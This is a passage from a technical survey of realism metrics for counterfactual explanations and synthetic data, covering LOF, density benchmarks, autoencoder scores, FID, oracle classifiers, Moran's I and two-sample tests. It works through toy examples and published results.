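Recent studies of counterfactuals use LOF in forms that look alike but are not comparable.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, report the ratio itself, which was close to 1 for their own method and all its competitors. They took this as evidence that the counterfactuals lie on the data manifold. The evidence is modest, since Q scores 1.05 in the toy data. One version of their method returns actual training records, which are realistic by construction.

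*CONFEX* labels each counterfactual +1 (ordinary) or −1 (outlier) using 20 neighbours from the target class, then averages the labels. An average of 0.72 therefore means that 86 per cent of the counterfactuals counted as ordinary. The labels don't show how isolated an outlier is, so a counterfactual just past the cutoff gets the same −1 as one a thousand times as isolated.

The counterfactual method in *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses the version from the Python library scikit-learn, which negates the ratio. The search rejects records that score −1.5 or lower. For the evaluation, Guerrero and Rojas convert this score, s, into an "affinity", exp(1 + s), and limit it to the range from 0 to 1.

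| Form | Value for an ordinary record | Value for Q, with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio (Turbal and colleagues) | near 1 | 1.05 |
| Negated ratio (Guerrero and Rojas, search) | near −1 | −1.05 |
| Affinity (Guerrero and Rojas, evaluation) | near 1 | 0.95 |
| Label (*CONFEX*) | +1 | +1, with a cutoff of 1.5 |

A score of −1 is therefore normal on the negated scale but the worst possible result as a label.

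LOF can also give a different result from a distance score on the same counterfactuals. *CONFEX* compared the Wachter method with ECCCo, the method of Altmeyer and colleagues, on Californian housing data. The counterfactuals from both methods had an average distance of 0.20 to the closest tenth of the target class. But the average LOF label was 0.47 for Wachter and −0.61 for ECCCo, so about 74 per cent of the Wachter counterfactuals and 20 per cent of the ECCCo ones counted as ordinary.

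Duplicate records can make the ratio useless. In the PPCEF experiments, average LOF values on HELOC, a home-loan dataset, reached tens or hundreds of millions. PPCEF's average was 1.08 when it explained one kind of neural model and 142 million when it explained another. Duplicates are a likely cause, because if more than k real records are identical, the distances between them are zero and their local density is infinite. Scikit-learn avoids dividing by zero by adding 10⁻¹⁰ to the average distance, which makes the density ten billion. A synthetic record slightly different from the duplicates then gets an enormous LOF, and a few such records determine the average.

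### The CEL benchmark

Studies use different data, models and scores, which makes their results hard to compare. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark that standardizes all three. It covers 14 counterfactual methods and 18 datasets, 13 for classification and 5 for regression. Each task uses a linear model and a neural network, with five-fold cross-validation.

CEL measures plausibility as the log-likelihood under a masked autoregressive flow, which transforms each column using the columns before it. It labels the records with the model's predictions, then fits a density for each class. A real person whom the model approves by mistake therefore contributes to the density of the approved class. Categories have no density in the ordinary sense, so CEL converts them into continuous values before fitting the densities.

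Most methods for individual cases almost always obtained the target class. Counterfactuals from CCHVAE, which searches within a learned compression of the data, and from PPCEF had high log-likelihoods. Those from DiCE and CADEX had lower ones, although CADEX's were the closest to the original instances. CCHVAE took 11.7 seconds on average, and CEGP, the slowest method, took 474.

Methods that look for one rule for everyone did less well. One of them, AReS, obtained the target class for only 17 per cent of people in a census dataset. Methods that find a rule for each subgroup obtained it more often, but a shift that suits the centre of a group can push people at its edge into regions with little data.

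For tasks that predict a number, the Wachter method had an average log-likelihood of 8.5 and was about nine times as fast as its only competitor. The 8.5 can't be interpreted by itself, because log-likelihood depends on the number of columns and how concentrated the data are. CEL scales numerical columns to between 0 and 1, where a uniform density has a logarithm of 0. If the data filled only a tenth of that range in each column, the log-density would be 2.3 per column, or 4.6 for two columns and 53 for 23. Log-likelihoods can therefore rank methods on one dataset, but averaging them across datasets gives most weight to those with many columns.

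### Judging a method by the score it optimises

CEL evaluates counterfactuals with the same kind of flow that PPCEF uses to generate them, so a high score for PPCEF is partly circular. CEL cites the PPCEF paper to justify this choice of flow, and the two papers share two authors.

Optimising a good measure can be reasonable, but every density estimate has errors, and a search that tries to raise the estimated density will tend to find places where the estimate is too high. If the same estimate is then used to evaluate the resulting instances, those errors will make them appear more realistic than they are.

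One way to check how much this matters is to compare the optimised score with one the method did not use. The 2024 results of Wielopolski and colleagues allow such a comparison between PPCEF and CBCE, a case-based method that builds counterfactuals from the values of real records.

| Dataset | Log density, PPCEF | Log density, CBCE | LOF, PPCEF | LOF, CBCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 1.69 | −5.81 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
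| Law | 2.05 | 1.28 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Audit | 51.64 | 54.97 | 42.5 million | 11.70 |
| HELOC | 32.42 | 28.01 | 64.7 million | 1.10 |
| Blobs | 3.00 | −35.52 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Digits | 44.42 | 23.72 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Wine | 9.72 | 2.13 | 1.01 | 1.06 |

PPCEF scores best on six of the seven datasets by log density but on only four by LOF, and its lead on those four is 0.05 or less. By isolation forest score, it is best on four and tied on one. Circular evaluation therefore cannot explain all of its advantage, but the density score makes that advantage look larger and more consistent than the other two scores do. On the digits, CBCE's records have a better LOF than PPCEF's but a much lower density, as would be expected if PPCEF's records lay closer to a density peak than real records do.

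A similar disagreement appears in CEL, where Furman and colleagues credit PPCEF and CCHVAE with high log-likelihood but say that SACE, a case-based method, stays closest to the data manifold. They trace SACE to the same 2020 paper on case-based counterfactuals that CBCE comes from.

The overlap is more direct in Guerrero and Rojas's method, which uses LOF in both its search and its evaluation. If both steps use the same real data, any record that passes the −1.5 limit has an affinity above 0.61. On a diabetes dataset, the method's average affinity was 0.98, compared with 0.27 for BayCon, a competing method without a LOF constraint.

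However, the constraint did not guarantee the result. On blood-donation data, the method's affinity averaged 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.32. That spread is too wide for every value to lie between 0.61 and 1, so some final counterfactuals must have scored below 0.61, possibly because the last step picks the closest suitable point from a new grid, apparently without checking LOF again.

On a nursery-school dataset, both methods typically changed one attribute by one step, but the new method's affinity was 1 and BayCon's was 0.37. The dataset contains every possible combination of its attributes, so both methods' counterfactuals should match real records, and the gap in affinity cannot reflect a difference in realism.

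*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) also uses LOF in both training and evaluation, but with less benefit to its own method. The method trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals and includes LOF in the training loss. On one census dataset, its two versions scored 1.11 and 1.23, while DiCE scored 1.03 without optimising LOF. On a larger one, they scored 1.92 and 6.83, while the best competitor scored 1.03. The training loss applies LOF to the network's compressed codes rather than to the finished records, which may explain why the benefit did not carry over to the records' scores.

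Markou and colleagues also calculate LOF only among the counterfactuals, without comparing them to real people, which is a more basic problem with their evaluation. Adding 100 to the age and education of all five toy people would leave their LOF values unchanged, although no such people could exist.

An evaluator can reduce circularity by using a different kind of estimator, fitted to real records that the method has not used. Scoring another set of real records in the same way provides a baseline. A synthetic set that scores much higher than this baseline is as suspicious as one that scores much lower.

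## Reconstruction and image-realism scores

Distance and density scores are easiest to use on tables with few columns. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 columns, one per pixel, and moving a digit slightly to the left changes many of them without making the image less realistic. Instead of raw pixels, researchers who evaluate images therefore often compare features that a neural network has learned.

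### Reconstruction error as distance from the data

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that compresses a record into a few numbers and a decoder that approximately rebuilds the record from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖², the squared distance between a real record x and its rebuilt version AE(x). A few numbers cannot describe every possible record, so the network has to rely on regularities in the real data. A record that breaks those regularities should have a larger reconstruction error, which serves as an estimate of the record's distance from the data manifold.

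The simplest autoencoder is linear and keeps one number per record. Fitted to the five toy people, it reconstructs each person as a point on the line where age equals education. It reconstructs B as (2.5, 2.5), with a squared error of 0.5, and the average error for the five people is 0.4. P and R are on the line, so their error is 0. It reconstructs Q as (3, 3), with an error of 8.

A person with age 50 and education 50 would also have an error of 0, because the line extends indefinitely. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that linear autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct records far outside the data, and they find similar failures in experiments with non-linear autoencoders on tabular and image data. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a record is realistic.

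### IM1 and IM2

An autoencoder trained on all the data also doesn't measure whether a counterfactual resembles the class it is meant to join. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) gives the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms but no floor space might raise the valuation above that figure. The altered house would still resemble houses in general, but not those valued above £500,000.

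They proposed two scores that use a separate autoencoder for each class. Let AEₜ be trained only on the target class, AEₒ only on the original class and AE on all classes. For a counterfactual x′,

IM1 = ‖x′ − AEₜ(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AEₒ(x′)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AEₜ(x′) − AE(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

Here ‖x′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x′, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both scores. An IM1 below 1 means that x′ resembles the target class more than the original class. IM2 measures how much the target-class autoencoder's reconstruction of x′ differs from the general autoencoder's. Van Looveren and Klaise reason that if the two reconstructions are similar, the target class describes x′ as well as the whole dataset does.

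IM1 is a ratio, so it can hide two large errors. Suppose a model refuses A, B and C and approves D and E, and each class has its own linear autoencoder. The refused class's autoencoder again uses the line where age equals education, and the approved class's autoencoder uses the line through D and E.

| Record | Error, approved class | Error, refused class | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 4.5 | 8 | 0.56 | 2.08 |
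| R | 0.5 | 0 | very large | 0.05 |

Q gets a good IM1 as an approved applicant, although its error with the approved class's autoencoder is above 0.5 and no real person has an error that large with their own class's autoencoder. R is right beside both approved people but gets a very bad IM1, because the refused class's line passes through it. IM2 ranks the two records correctly here. Real autoencoders are more flexible than these, but the ratio works in the same way, so reporting the two errors separately is safer.

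Van Looveren and Klaise tested the scores in 2019 on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. In one example, the model classified an altered 5 as a 3 although it still looked like a 5. Its IM1 was 1.81, compared with 1.04 for an altered 5 that had become a recognisable 6. Counterfactuals from a basic search had an average IM1 of 1.56 over 1,500 examples. Adding a penalty on the general autoencoder's reconstruction error reduced this to 1.36. Adding a different term, which pulls the search towards a "prototype", reduced it to 1.16. The prototype is the average encoding of nearby training examples from another class, so this result fits their argument that realism depends on the class.

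Later work found problems with both scores. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, compared the scores of real MNIST digits from the target class with those of random images from EMNIST, a different dataset. A useful score should separate the two groups easily. IM1 did, but IM2 showed no significant difference, so they stopped using IM2.

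In a harder comparison by Schut's group, the prototype method did not score better on IM1 than JSMA, an adversarial attack that makes small changes to an input to fool a model. On MNIST, the average IM1 was 1.11 for JSMA and 1.12 for the prototype method. On a breast-cancer dataset, JSMA did much better, with 1.06 against 2.81. Van Looveren and Klaise had reported 0.94 for the same version of their prototype method on that dataset, and Schut's group could not reproduce the figure even with the original number of test records. Each group trained its own autoencoders and classifiers, so it is unclear whether the counterfactuals or the evaluation caused the gap.

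### Fréchet Inception Distance

IM1 and IM2 score one counterfactual at a time, whereas Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares whole sets of images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) to evaluate image generators.

1. Pass the real and the synthetic images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and record the values in one of its last layers.
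2. Calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of those values for each set.
3. Treat each set as a Gaussian and calculate the distance between the two:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the averages of the two sets, and the second compares how the features vary and correlate. Lower values mean the sets are more alike.

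With age and education in place of Inception's features, the distance between the set P, Q and R and the five real people is 2.76. The difference in average education contributes 1.78, and the covariances contribute 0.98.

FID favors methods that barely change the original. If we add 0.1 to the education of each of the five people and compare the result with the originals, the covariances match exactly and the distance is only 0.01. This bias matters for counterfactual images in particular because they usually share most of their pixels with the originals. FID also ignores which counterfactual belongs to which case, so a generator that produced realistic images without using the inputs would score well.

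### How the scores behave on three image datasets

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, examined what these scores respond to. They chose three methods that produce visibly different images:

- a gradient method, based on the search by Wachter and colleagues, which makes small, scattered changes
- Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method
- a generative method of their own, which changes more of the image but produces more realistic results

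The experiments applied the methods to MNIST, FakeMNIST and CelebA-HQ. In FakeMNIST, the digits are irrelevant and a few coloured pixels in the top-left corner determine the label, so a good counterfactual should change only those pixels. CelebA-HQ contains photographs of faces, and the task was to change whether a classifier detects makeup.

The images were smaller than those Inception expects, so the researchers calculated FID with 256 features from a different classifier. They also introduced the oracle score, the percentage of counterfactuals that a second classifier assigns to the same class as the first does.

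| Dataset | Method | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST | gradient | 1.22 | 0.49 | 253 | 88% |
| FakeMNIST | prototype | 1.03 | 1.23 | 310 | 56% |
| FakeMNIST | generative | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 100% |
| MNIST | gradient | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50 | 73% |
| MNIST | prototype | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308 | 38% |
| MNIST | generative | 0.88 | 0.17 | 91 | 93% |
| CelebA-HQ | gradient | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 83% |
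| CelebA-HQ | prototype | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 33% |
| CelebA-HQ | generative | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 90% |

On FakeMNIST, the generative method scored best on every metric. On MNIST, the gradient method had the best FID, although its target digits were harder to recognise. On CelebA-HQ, the generative method had the best FID but the worst IM1 and IM2. The IM1 values on CelebA-HQ were also close together (0.98, 0.99 and 1.03), so they barely reflected the large visible differences between the images.

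The gradient method probably scores well on faces because a barely altered image has almost the same reconstruction errors as the original. Faces with and without makeup are otherwise very similar, so the two class autoencoders learn much the same thing and the ratio of their errors stays near 1. Digits differ more between classes, which would explain why IM1 was more informative on MNIST.

The researchers judged realism by looking at examples themselves and did not ask other people to rate the images. The generative method explains its own classifier, while the other two explain a separate one, so the table does not compare the methods under identical conditions. These limits matter less for the main finding, because the scores contradict one another on the same images.

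Both scores can also be misleading for single images. One nearly black image had a better IM2 than a recognisable 8, probably because both autoencoders can easily rebuild an almost empty image in the same way. More generally, IM2 fell as the researchers darkened images. To test IM1, they changed a 1 into a 7 and into a 0. The results looked similarly realistic, but the 7 scored twice as well, possibly because it has fewer white pixels to reconstruct. IM1 is therefore more useful when averaged over many images than for judging a single one.

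Pixel scaling also affects the values. The MNIST figures above use pixels from −0.5 to 0.5. Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the same counterfactuals to run from 0 to 1 and trained new evaluation models to match. The prototype method's IM2 (times 100) rose from 0.53 to 1.94, and the generative method's rose from 0.17 to 1.47. The generative method was best on both scales, but comparing the prototype method's 0.53 from one paper with the generative method's 1.47 from another would make the prototype method look better.

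IM2 values depend on how pixels are scaled, partly because IM2 divides by the sum of absolute pixel values. For a completely black MNIST image, that sum is 392 if black is −0.5 but zero if black is 0. Most of a digit image is black, so the second scale makes the denominator much smaller. The researchers suspect that scaling helps explain a roughly tenfold difference between the IM2 values in two earlier papers. They recommend that everyone use a common set of evaluation models with one fixed scale.

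### Asking a second classifier

The oracle score was one of two remedies that Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed for the good scores given to tiny changes. Both rest on the assumption that adversarial changes exploit quirks of one particular model, so a separately trained model should be less sensitive to them. If f is the model being explained, o the second classifier and C the set of counterfactuals, the score is

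oracle = (1/|C|) · Σ 1[f(c) = o(c)], over all c in C

where 1[·] equals 1 if the two classifiers agree and 0 otherwise. It put the generative method first on all three datasets. The second classifier had the same architecture as the model that the gradient and prototype methods explained, which should have favoured those two methods if it favoured any.

The difference between methods was often small, however. On faces, the gradient method scored 83 per cent, only seven points below the generative method. The score cannot detect adversarial changes that fool several models at once. It also depends on how the second classifier was trained, since rescaling the pixels reduced the gradient method's score on MNIST from 73 to 48 per cent.

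A high oracle score does not by itself show that an image is realistic, because the second classifier was trained to recognise classes, not to tell real images from synthetic ones. A low score is also ambiguous, because a counterfactual that correctly exposes the explained model's reliance on an odd feature will count as a failure if the second classifier ignores that feature.

The second remedy, the Label Variation Score (LVS), requires data with several labels per image. For each label l, a separate classifier oₗ estimates the label's probabilities before and after the change:

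LVSₗ = (1/|X|) · Σ JS(oₗ(x), oₗ(x′)), over all test images x in X

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they differ. It is 0.53 bits if the probability of lipstick falls from 90 to 10 per cent, but only 0.01 bits if it falls from 90 to 80 per cent.

A good counterfactual should have a high LVS for the target label and a low one for unrelated labels. On FakeMNIST, the generative method had a high LVS for the label set by the coloured pixels and an LVS of zero for the digit, while the other two methods also altered the digit. On faces, the generative method changed the predictions for makeup, lipstick and attractiveness more than those for smiling and high cheekbones. The prototype method had less effect on all five, which suggests its changes worked mainly on the model they were designed for.

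LVS cannot detect changes to anything without a label, such as the background of a photograph. An evaluator must also decide which labels may reasonably change together, as makeup and lipstick do. Because the divergence is symmetric, adding lipstick and removing it can produce the same score.

Variants of the oracle score remain in use. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports a "non-adversarial rate". Among the counterfactuals that change the explained model's prediction, this is the share that also change a retrained model's prediction. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) use separately trained predictors to check whether an intended change occurred, and FID to measure realism. Hvilshøj and colleagues recommended a similar pairing of FID with LVS or the oracle score.

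### Splitting the data before calculating FID

FID's bias towards tiny changes has a more direct remedy. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret and colleagues (2023) generated images with an adversarial attack and then refined them with a diffusion model. The unrefined images had a low FID even though they could contain visible artefacts. The researchers attributed the low score to including each original and its counterfactual in the same comparison.

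Their split FID (sFID) divides the images into two halves, compares the counterfactuals from one half with the originals from the other, does the same in reverse and averages the two results. Each counterfactual is therefore compared with a set that excludes its own original, so a barely changed image no longer gains from its similarity to that original. The result depends on how the images are divided, so *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) repeats the process ten times and takes the average.

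Splitting removes the advantage of comparing an image with itself, but a barely altered photograph will still score well because it is realistic. The oracle score better measures whether the change is meaningful.

Small differences in sFID are also hard to interpret. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) report an sFID of 11.42 for their method on CelebA faces and 11.65 for a competitor. The gap is 2 per cent, although the competitor's faces often had glowing teeth and plastic-looking skin. When they pushed the competitor to change every prediction, its sFID rose above 24, so sFID did reflect severe damage. They describe their version as comparing local windows within the images, which is not part of the 2023 definition, so sFID values from different papers may not be comparable.

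### The choice of target class

All these results depend on the counterfactual's target class. Van Looveren and Klaise let the search choose the easiest class. Schut's group specified a target for each image, and thought this was probably why the prototype method's digits looked less realistic in their experiment than in the original paper. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) found that a diffusion method had difficulty producing valid counterfactuals when the target class was very different in meaning from the original.

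In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically. They ran five counterfactual methods on nine neural architectures, six for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each setting they used 100 images and tried every possible target class. Two of the methods were versions of the Wachter search and the prototype method. The other three, Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE, search among the images that can be produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN), another kind of image generator.

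On MNIST, PIECE's success rate depended heavily on the target class. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57 per cent of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9 per cent. Overall, it succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts, though it reached at least one target class for 79 per cent of images. Testing only the easiest target would have made PIECE look far more reliable.

### Moran's I

Kareem's group also proposed a new check on realism that needs neither an autoencoder nor any real images for comparison. Moran's I, a statistic from 1948 that geographers use to study maps, measures whether neighbouring places have similar values. For an image with n pixels,

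I = (n/W) · ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and x̄ is the average brightness. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixels i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. Values near 1 indicate large smooth areas, values near 0 indicate random noise, and negative values indicate that neighbours tend to differ. In a single row of four pixels, two black ones followed by two white ones give 0.33, while alternating black and white gives −1.

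Kareem and colleagues count all eight surrounding pixels as neighbours when computing Moran's I. A large checkerboard then scores about 0 instead of −1, because each inner pixel has four neighbours of the opposite colour and four of the same colour. Moran's I can still be used to tell a checkerboard from a clean digit, but not from noise.

In one example, the original image of a 7 scored 0.72. The prototype method's altered version, meant to be a 3, had a checkerboard pattern in one corner and scored 0.45. The altered versions from the other methods shown scored between 0.69 and 0.73.

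Moran's I detects scattered or speckled pixels but doesn't measure whether an image's content is realistic, so a smooth grey blob would score higher than any real digit. Tiny adversarial changes barely affect it, which is a likely reason the Wachter method, which made the smallest changes on MNIST, scored almost as well as the GAN-based methods. Kareem and colleagues therefore present Moran's I as a way to filter out certain bad images, alongside other scores.

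### Disagreement between the scores

The average results on MNIST show how much the choice of score matters.

| Method | Success | IM1 (lower is better) | IM2 (lower is better) | "Implausibility" (higher is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 61% | 1.60 | 0.111 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 3.46 | 0.108 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 3.31 | 0.109 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
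| PIECE | 27% | 3.03 | 0.088 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Prototype | 67% | 1.08 | 0.253 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The "implausibility" column seems to measure plausibility, so higher values are better. Kareem's group started from Altmeyer and colleagues' average distance to the target class, for which lower values are better, but for images they replaced distance with structural similarity, which increases as two images become more alike. Some of their CIFAR-10 averages are slightly negative, which is possible for structural similarity but not for a distance.

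On this reading, the prototype method has the best IM1 but the worst scores on the other three realism measures. Its search penalises autoencoder reconstruction error and pulls the image towards the target class, which is close to what IM1 measures, so its good IM1 may be partly circular. In 2021, Hvilshøj and colleagues had found a similar pattern on MNIST, where the prototype method tied with the gradient method on IM1 but had by far the worst FID and oracle score.

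The IM1 averages for the three GAN-based methods are also unstable. IM1 cannot be negative, so their standard deviations of about 10 mean that a few extreme ratios account for much of the average. The realism scores cover only successful counterfactuals, so PIECE's good results apply only to the roughly one in four attempts that worked.

On CIFAR-10, IM1 varied little across the five methods, from 1.02 to 1.08, much as it had on faces in the earlier study. The similarity scores were all within about 0.01 of zero. Two photographs of the same kind of object may have little in common pixel by pixel, so a low similarity score is weak evidence about realism.

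Kareem and colleagues then used rank correlations to measure how well the metrics agreed on individual counterfactuals, with 22,877 images from MNIST and 12,353 from CIFAR-10. Low IM1 and high similarity are both good, so the two would have a strong negative correlation if they agreed. Their correlation was 0.014 on MNIST and −0.066 on CIFAR-10. Moran's I and similarity should correlate positively, but their correlations were only 0.26 and 0.17. All four correlations were statistically significant, but with samples this large even a negligible correlation can be significant.

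Even the modest agreement between Moran's I and similarity came largely from the prototype method, whose images formed a separate cluster with low values on both. The two scores can both be low for conspicuously bad images but rank the rest differently. Kareem and colleagues conclude that no single score is sufficient, and they plan a user study to test how well the scores match human judgement.

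## Tests of whether synthetic data can be told apart from real data

One way to compare real and synthetic data is to mix the records and test whether they can be told apart. This is more general than Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images only by the averages and covariances of their features.

### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of records could have come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, described a version that needs only an ordinary classifier.

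1. Take equal numbers of real and synthetic records and label each one as real or synthetic.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test records.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

If the real and synthetic records come from the same distribution, the classifier has a 50 per cent chance of being right about each test record. Over n test records, its accuracy has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 100 test records, an accuracy above about 0.58 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

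The test is valid with any classifier, as *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) notes. A weak classifier doesn't cause extra false alarms, but it misses real differences, so a failure to tell the sets apart may reflect a weak classifier rather than realistic data.

Many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. According to a Google developer guide, the AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If synthetic records are the positives, an AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot separate the two sets, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Researchers usually average the AUC over several splits of the data, a procedure called cross-validation.

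Suppose a classifier ranks toy records with more education as more likely to be synthetic. Q and R each rank above four of the five real people and tie with D. P ranks above A and C and ties with B. Counting each tie as half a correct ranking gives 11.5 out of 15, an AUC of 0.77.

Always guessing the larger group can raise a classifier's accuracy but not its AUC. With 5,000 LIME samples and 1,000 real records, a classifier that always answered "synthetic" would be right 83 per cent of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5.

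Eight records are far too few for a real test. A classifier test uses up part of the data for training, which *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists as a general disadvantage. LIME can generate as many samples as an evaluator wants, but there may be few real records near the case being explained.

The classifier also gives each record its own probability of being real. With equal numbers of real and synthetic records, the ideal value for a record z is

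p(z) / (p(z) + q(z))

where p is the density of the real data and q that of the synthetic data. A low value can mean that real people like z are rare, but also that the method generates too many of them. If a neighbourhood consisted of thousands of near-copies of P, the classifier would label P as synthetic, although P is an ordinary person.

The oracle score for images also relies on a second classifier, but that one predicts an image's class, not whether the image is real.

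### Column tests and maximum mean discrepancy

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one column at a time. Let F(t) be the share of records with a value of t or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the real and synthetic shares:

D = max |F_real(t) − F_syn(t)|, over all values t

D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For P, Q and R against the five real people, D is 0.13 for age and 0.47 for education. The gap for education is largest at 4, where four of the five real people have an education of 4 or less but only one of the three synthetic people does. With so few records, even 0.47 is far from statistically significant.

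Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two records are. A common choice is k(x, z) = exp(−d(x, z)²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the width σ. If x and x′ are real records and z and z′ synthetic ones, then

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(z, z′) − 2 · mean k(x, z)

The first two terms measure similarity within each set, and the third measures similarity between the sets. With a suitable kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

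### Shuffling the columns

Some of these tests can't detect when the link between columns is lost. For example, shuffling each column of the toy data independently could give (1,5), (2,1), (3,3), (4,4) and (5,2), which includes both Q and P. The ages and education levels are the same as before, but the link between them is gone.

The result of a single shuffle of five people depends heavily on chance, so the table compares the real people with all 25 combinations of age and education, each equally likely. This matches the average result of many shuffles.

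| Test | Result | Value if nothing differs |
|---|---|---|
| KS on age | 0 | 0 |
| KS on education | 0 | 0 |
| AUC, logistic regression on age and education | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC, ranking by the product of deviations | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| AUC, best possible classifier | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| MMD², σ = 1 | 0.090 | 0 |
| MMD², σ = 10 | 0.0003 | 0 |

The KS test cannot detect the change because each column keeps its distribution. Logistic regression also fails because it relies on a weighted sum of the columns. When every column has the same average in both sets, the best-fitting weights are all zero, so the model gives every record a probability of 0.5.

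A classifier that can combine columns does better. For example, it can multiply each person's deviation from the average age by their deviation from the average education. The product is positive for people who follow the trend and negative for people like Q, and ranking records by it gives an AUC of 0.73. The best possible classifier checks whether a record matches one of the five real combinations, which gives an AUC of 0.90. It cannot reach 1 because one in five shuffled records matches a real person.

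MMD also detects the broken link, but its value depends on the kernel. At a kernel width of 10, all the toy records count as almost identical, so the measured difference nearly disappears.

Logistic regression can miss a difference between two datasets even when products of columns are added. In a 2016 experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab generated pairs in which the second value was the cosine of the first plus some noise, and compared them with shuffled pairs. The cosine curve is symmetric around zero, so the two values are uncorrelated and their product has the same average before and after shuffling. Logistic regression with a product term would therefore fail. A small neural network detected the difference, and needed fewer records than the other tests they tried.

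LIME's default method for tables draws each column independently, so its samples resemble a dataset in which each column has been shuffled separately. Column tests and simple logistic detectors are therefore least sensitive to LIME's main defect, which is that its samples lose the relationships between columns.

### What gives synthetic tables away

In *What’s Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025) examined which features classifiers use to detect synthetic tables. They trained classifiers on tables from six generators, using eleven datasets. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, consistently detected synthetic data better than logistic regression, probably partly because trees can use combinations of columns.

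The researchers then applied explanation methods to the detector. In one example, a diffusion model called TabSyn had generated copies of a census dataset with 47,876 people and 14 columns. Age, weekly working hours and education were among the columns that most helped to identify the synthetic people. Combinations of columns also helped, especially education with occupation.

One synthetic record described a 17-year-old woman who had left school after the seventh or eighth grade. The detector gave the record a 3.6 per cent chance of being real. Only 0.7 per cent of real 17-year-olds in the data had that level of education, and the real people with it were 49 on average. Her education alone made the record look slightly more real, but its combination with her age made the record look synthetic.

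As with Q, neither of her values is unusual alone. However, a check on the overall correlation would have missed her. The correlation between age and education was only 0.03 across the whole dataset, because most adults have finished their education, but it was 0.54 among people aged 20 or under.

Kapar and colleagues also generated counterfactuals to find changes that would make the detector classify the woman's synthetic record as real. One counterfactual left her education unchanged but made her five years older, added 15 working hours a week and adjusted her survey weight, the number of people that a record represents. Such counterfactuals could help someone repair a generator, but they show only what would change this detector's classification.

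Methods for explaining a detector can themselves create unrealistic records. One method Kapar's group used, permutation importance, shuffles a column and measures how much worse the detector performs. They acknowledge that shuffling can create records far from the data when columns are strongly correlated.

### Differences that don't matter

A strong classifier can also be too sensitive. In the census data, education takes only whole numbers, but TabSyn generated some fractional values. Kapar and colleagues warn that a detector may pick up differences in numerical precision that have no practical importance.

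The same problem would affect LIME. By default it draws numerical values from a continuous distribution, so a sample close to P might be (3.1, 2.8), with 2.8 for education. A detector could identify almost every sample by checking whether education is a whole number, and would reach an AUC near 1 even if every sample followed the trend. Whether this matters depends on the model being explained. A decision tree that splits education at 3.5, for example, treats 2.8 and 3 the same. Rounding the education values before the test would force the detector to rely on other differences.

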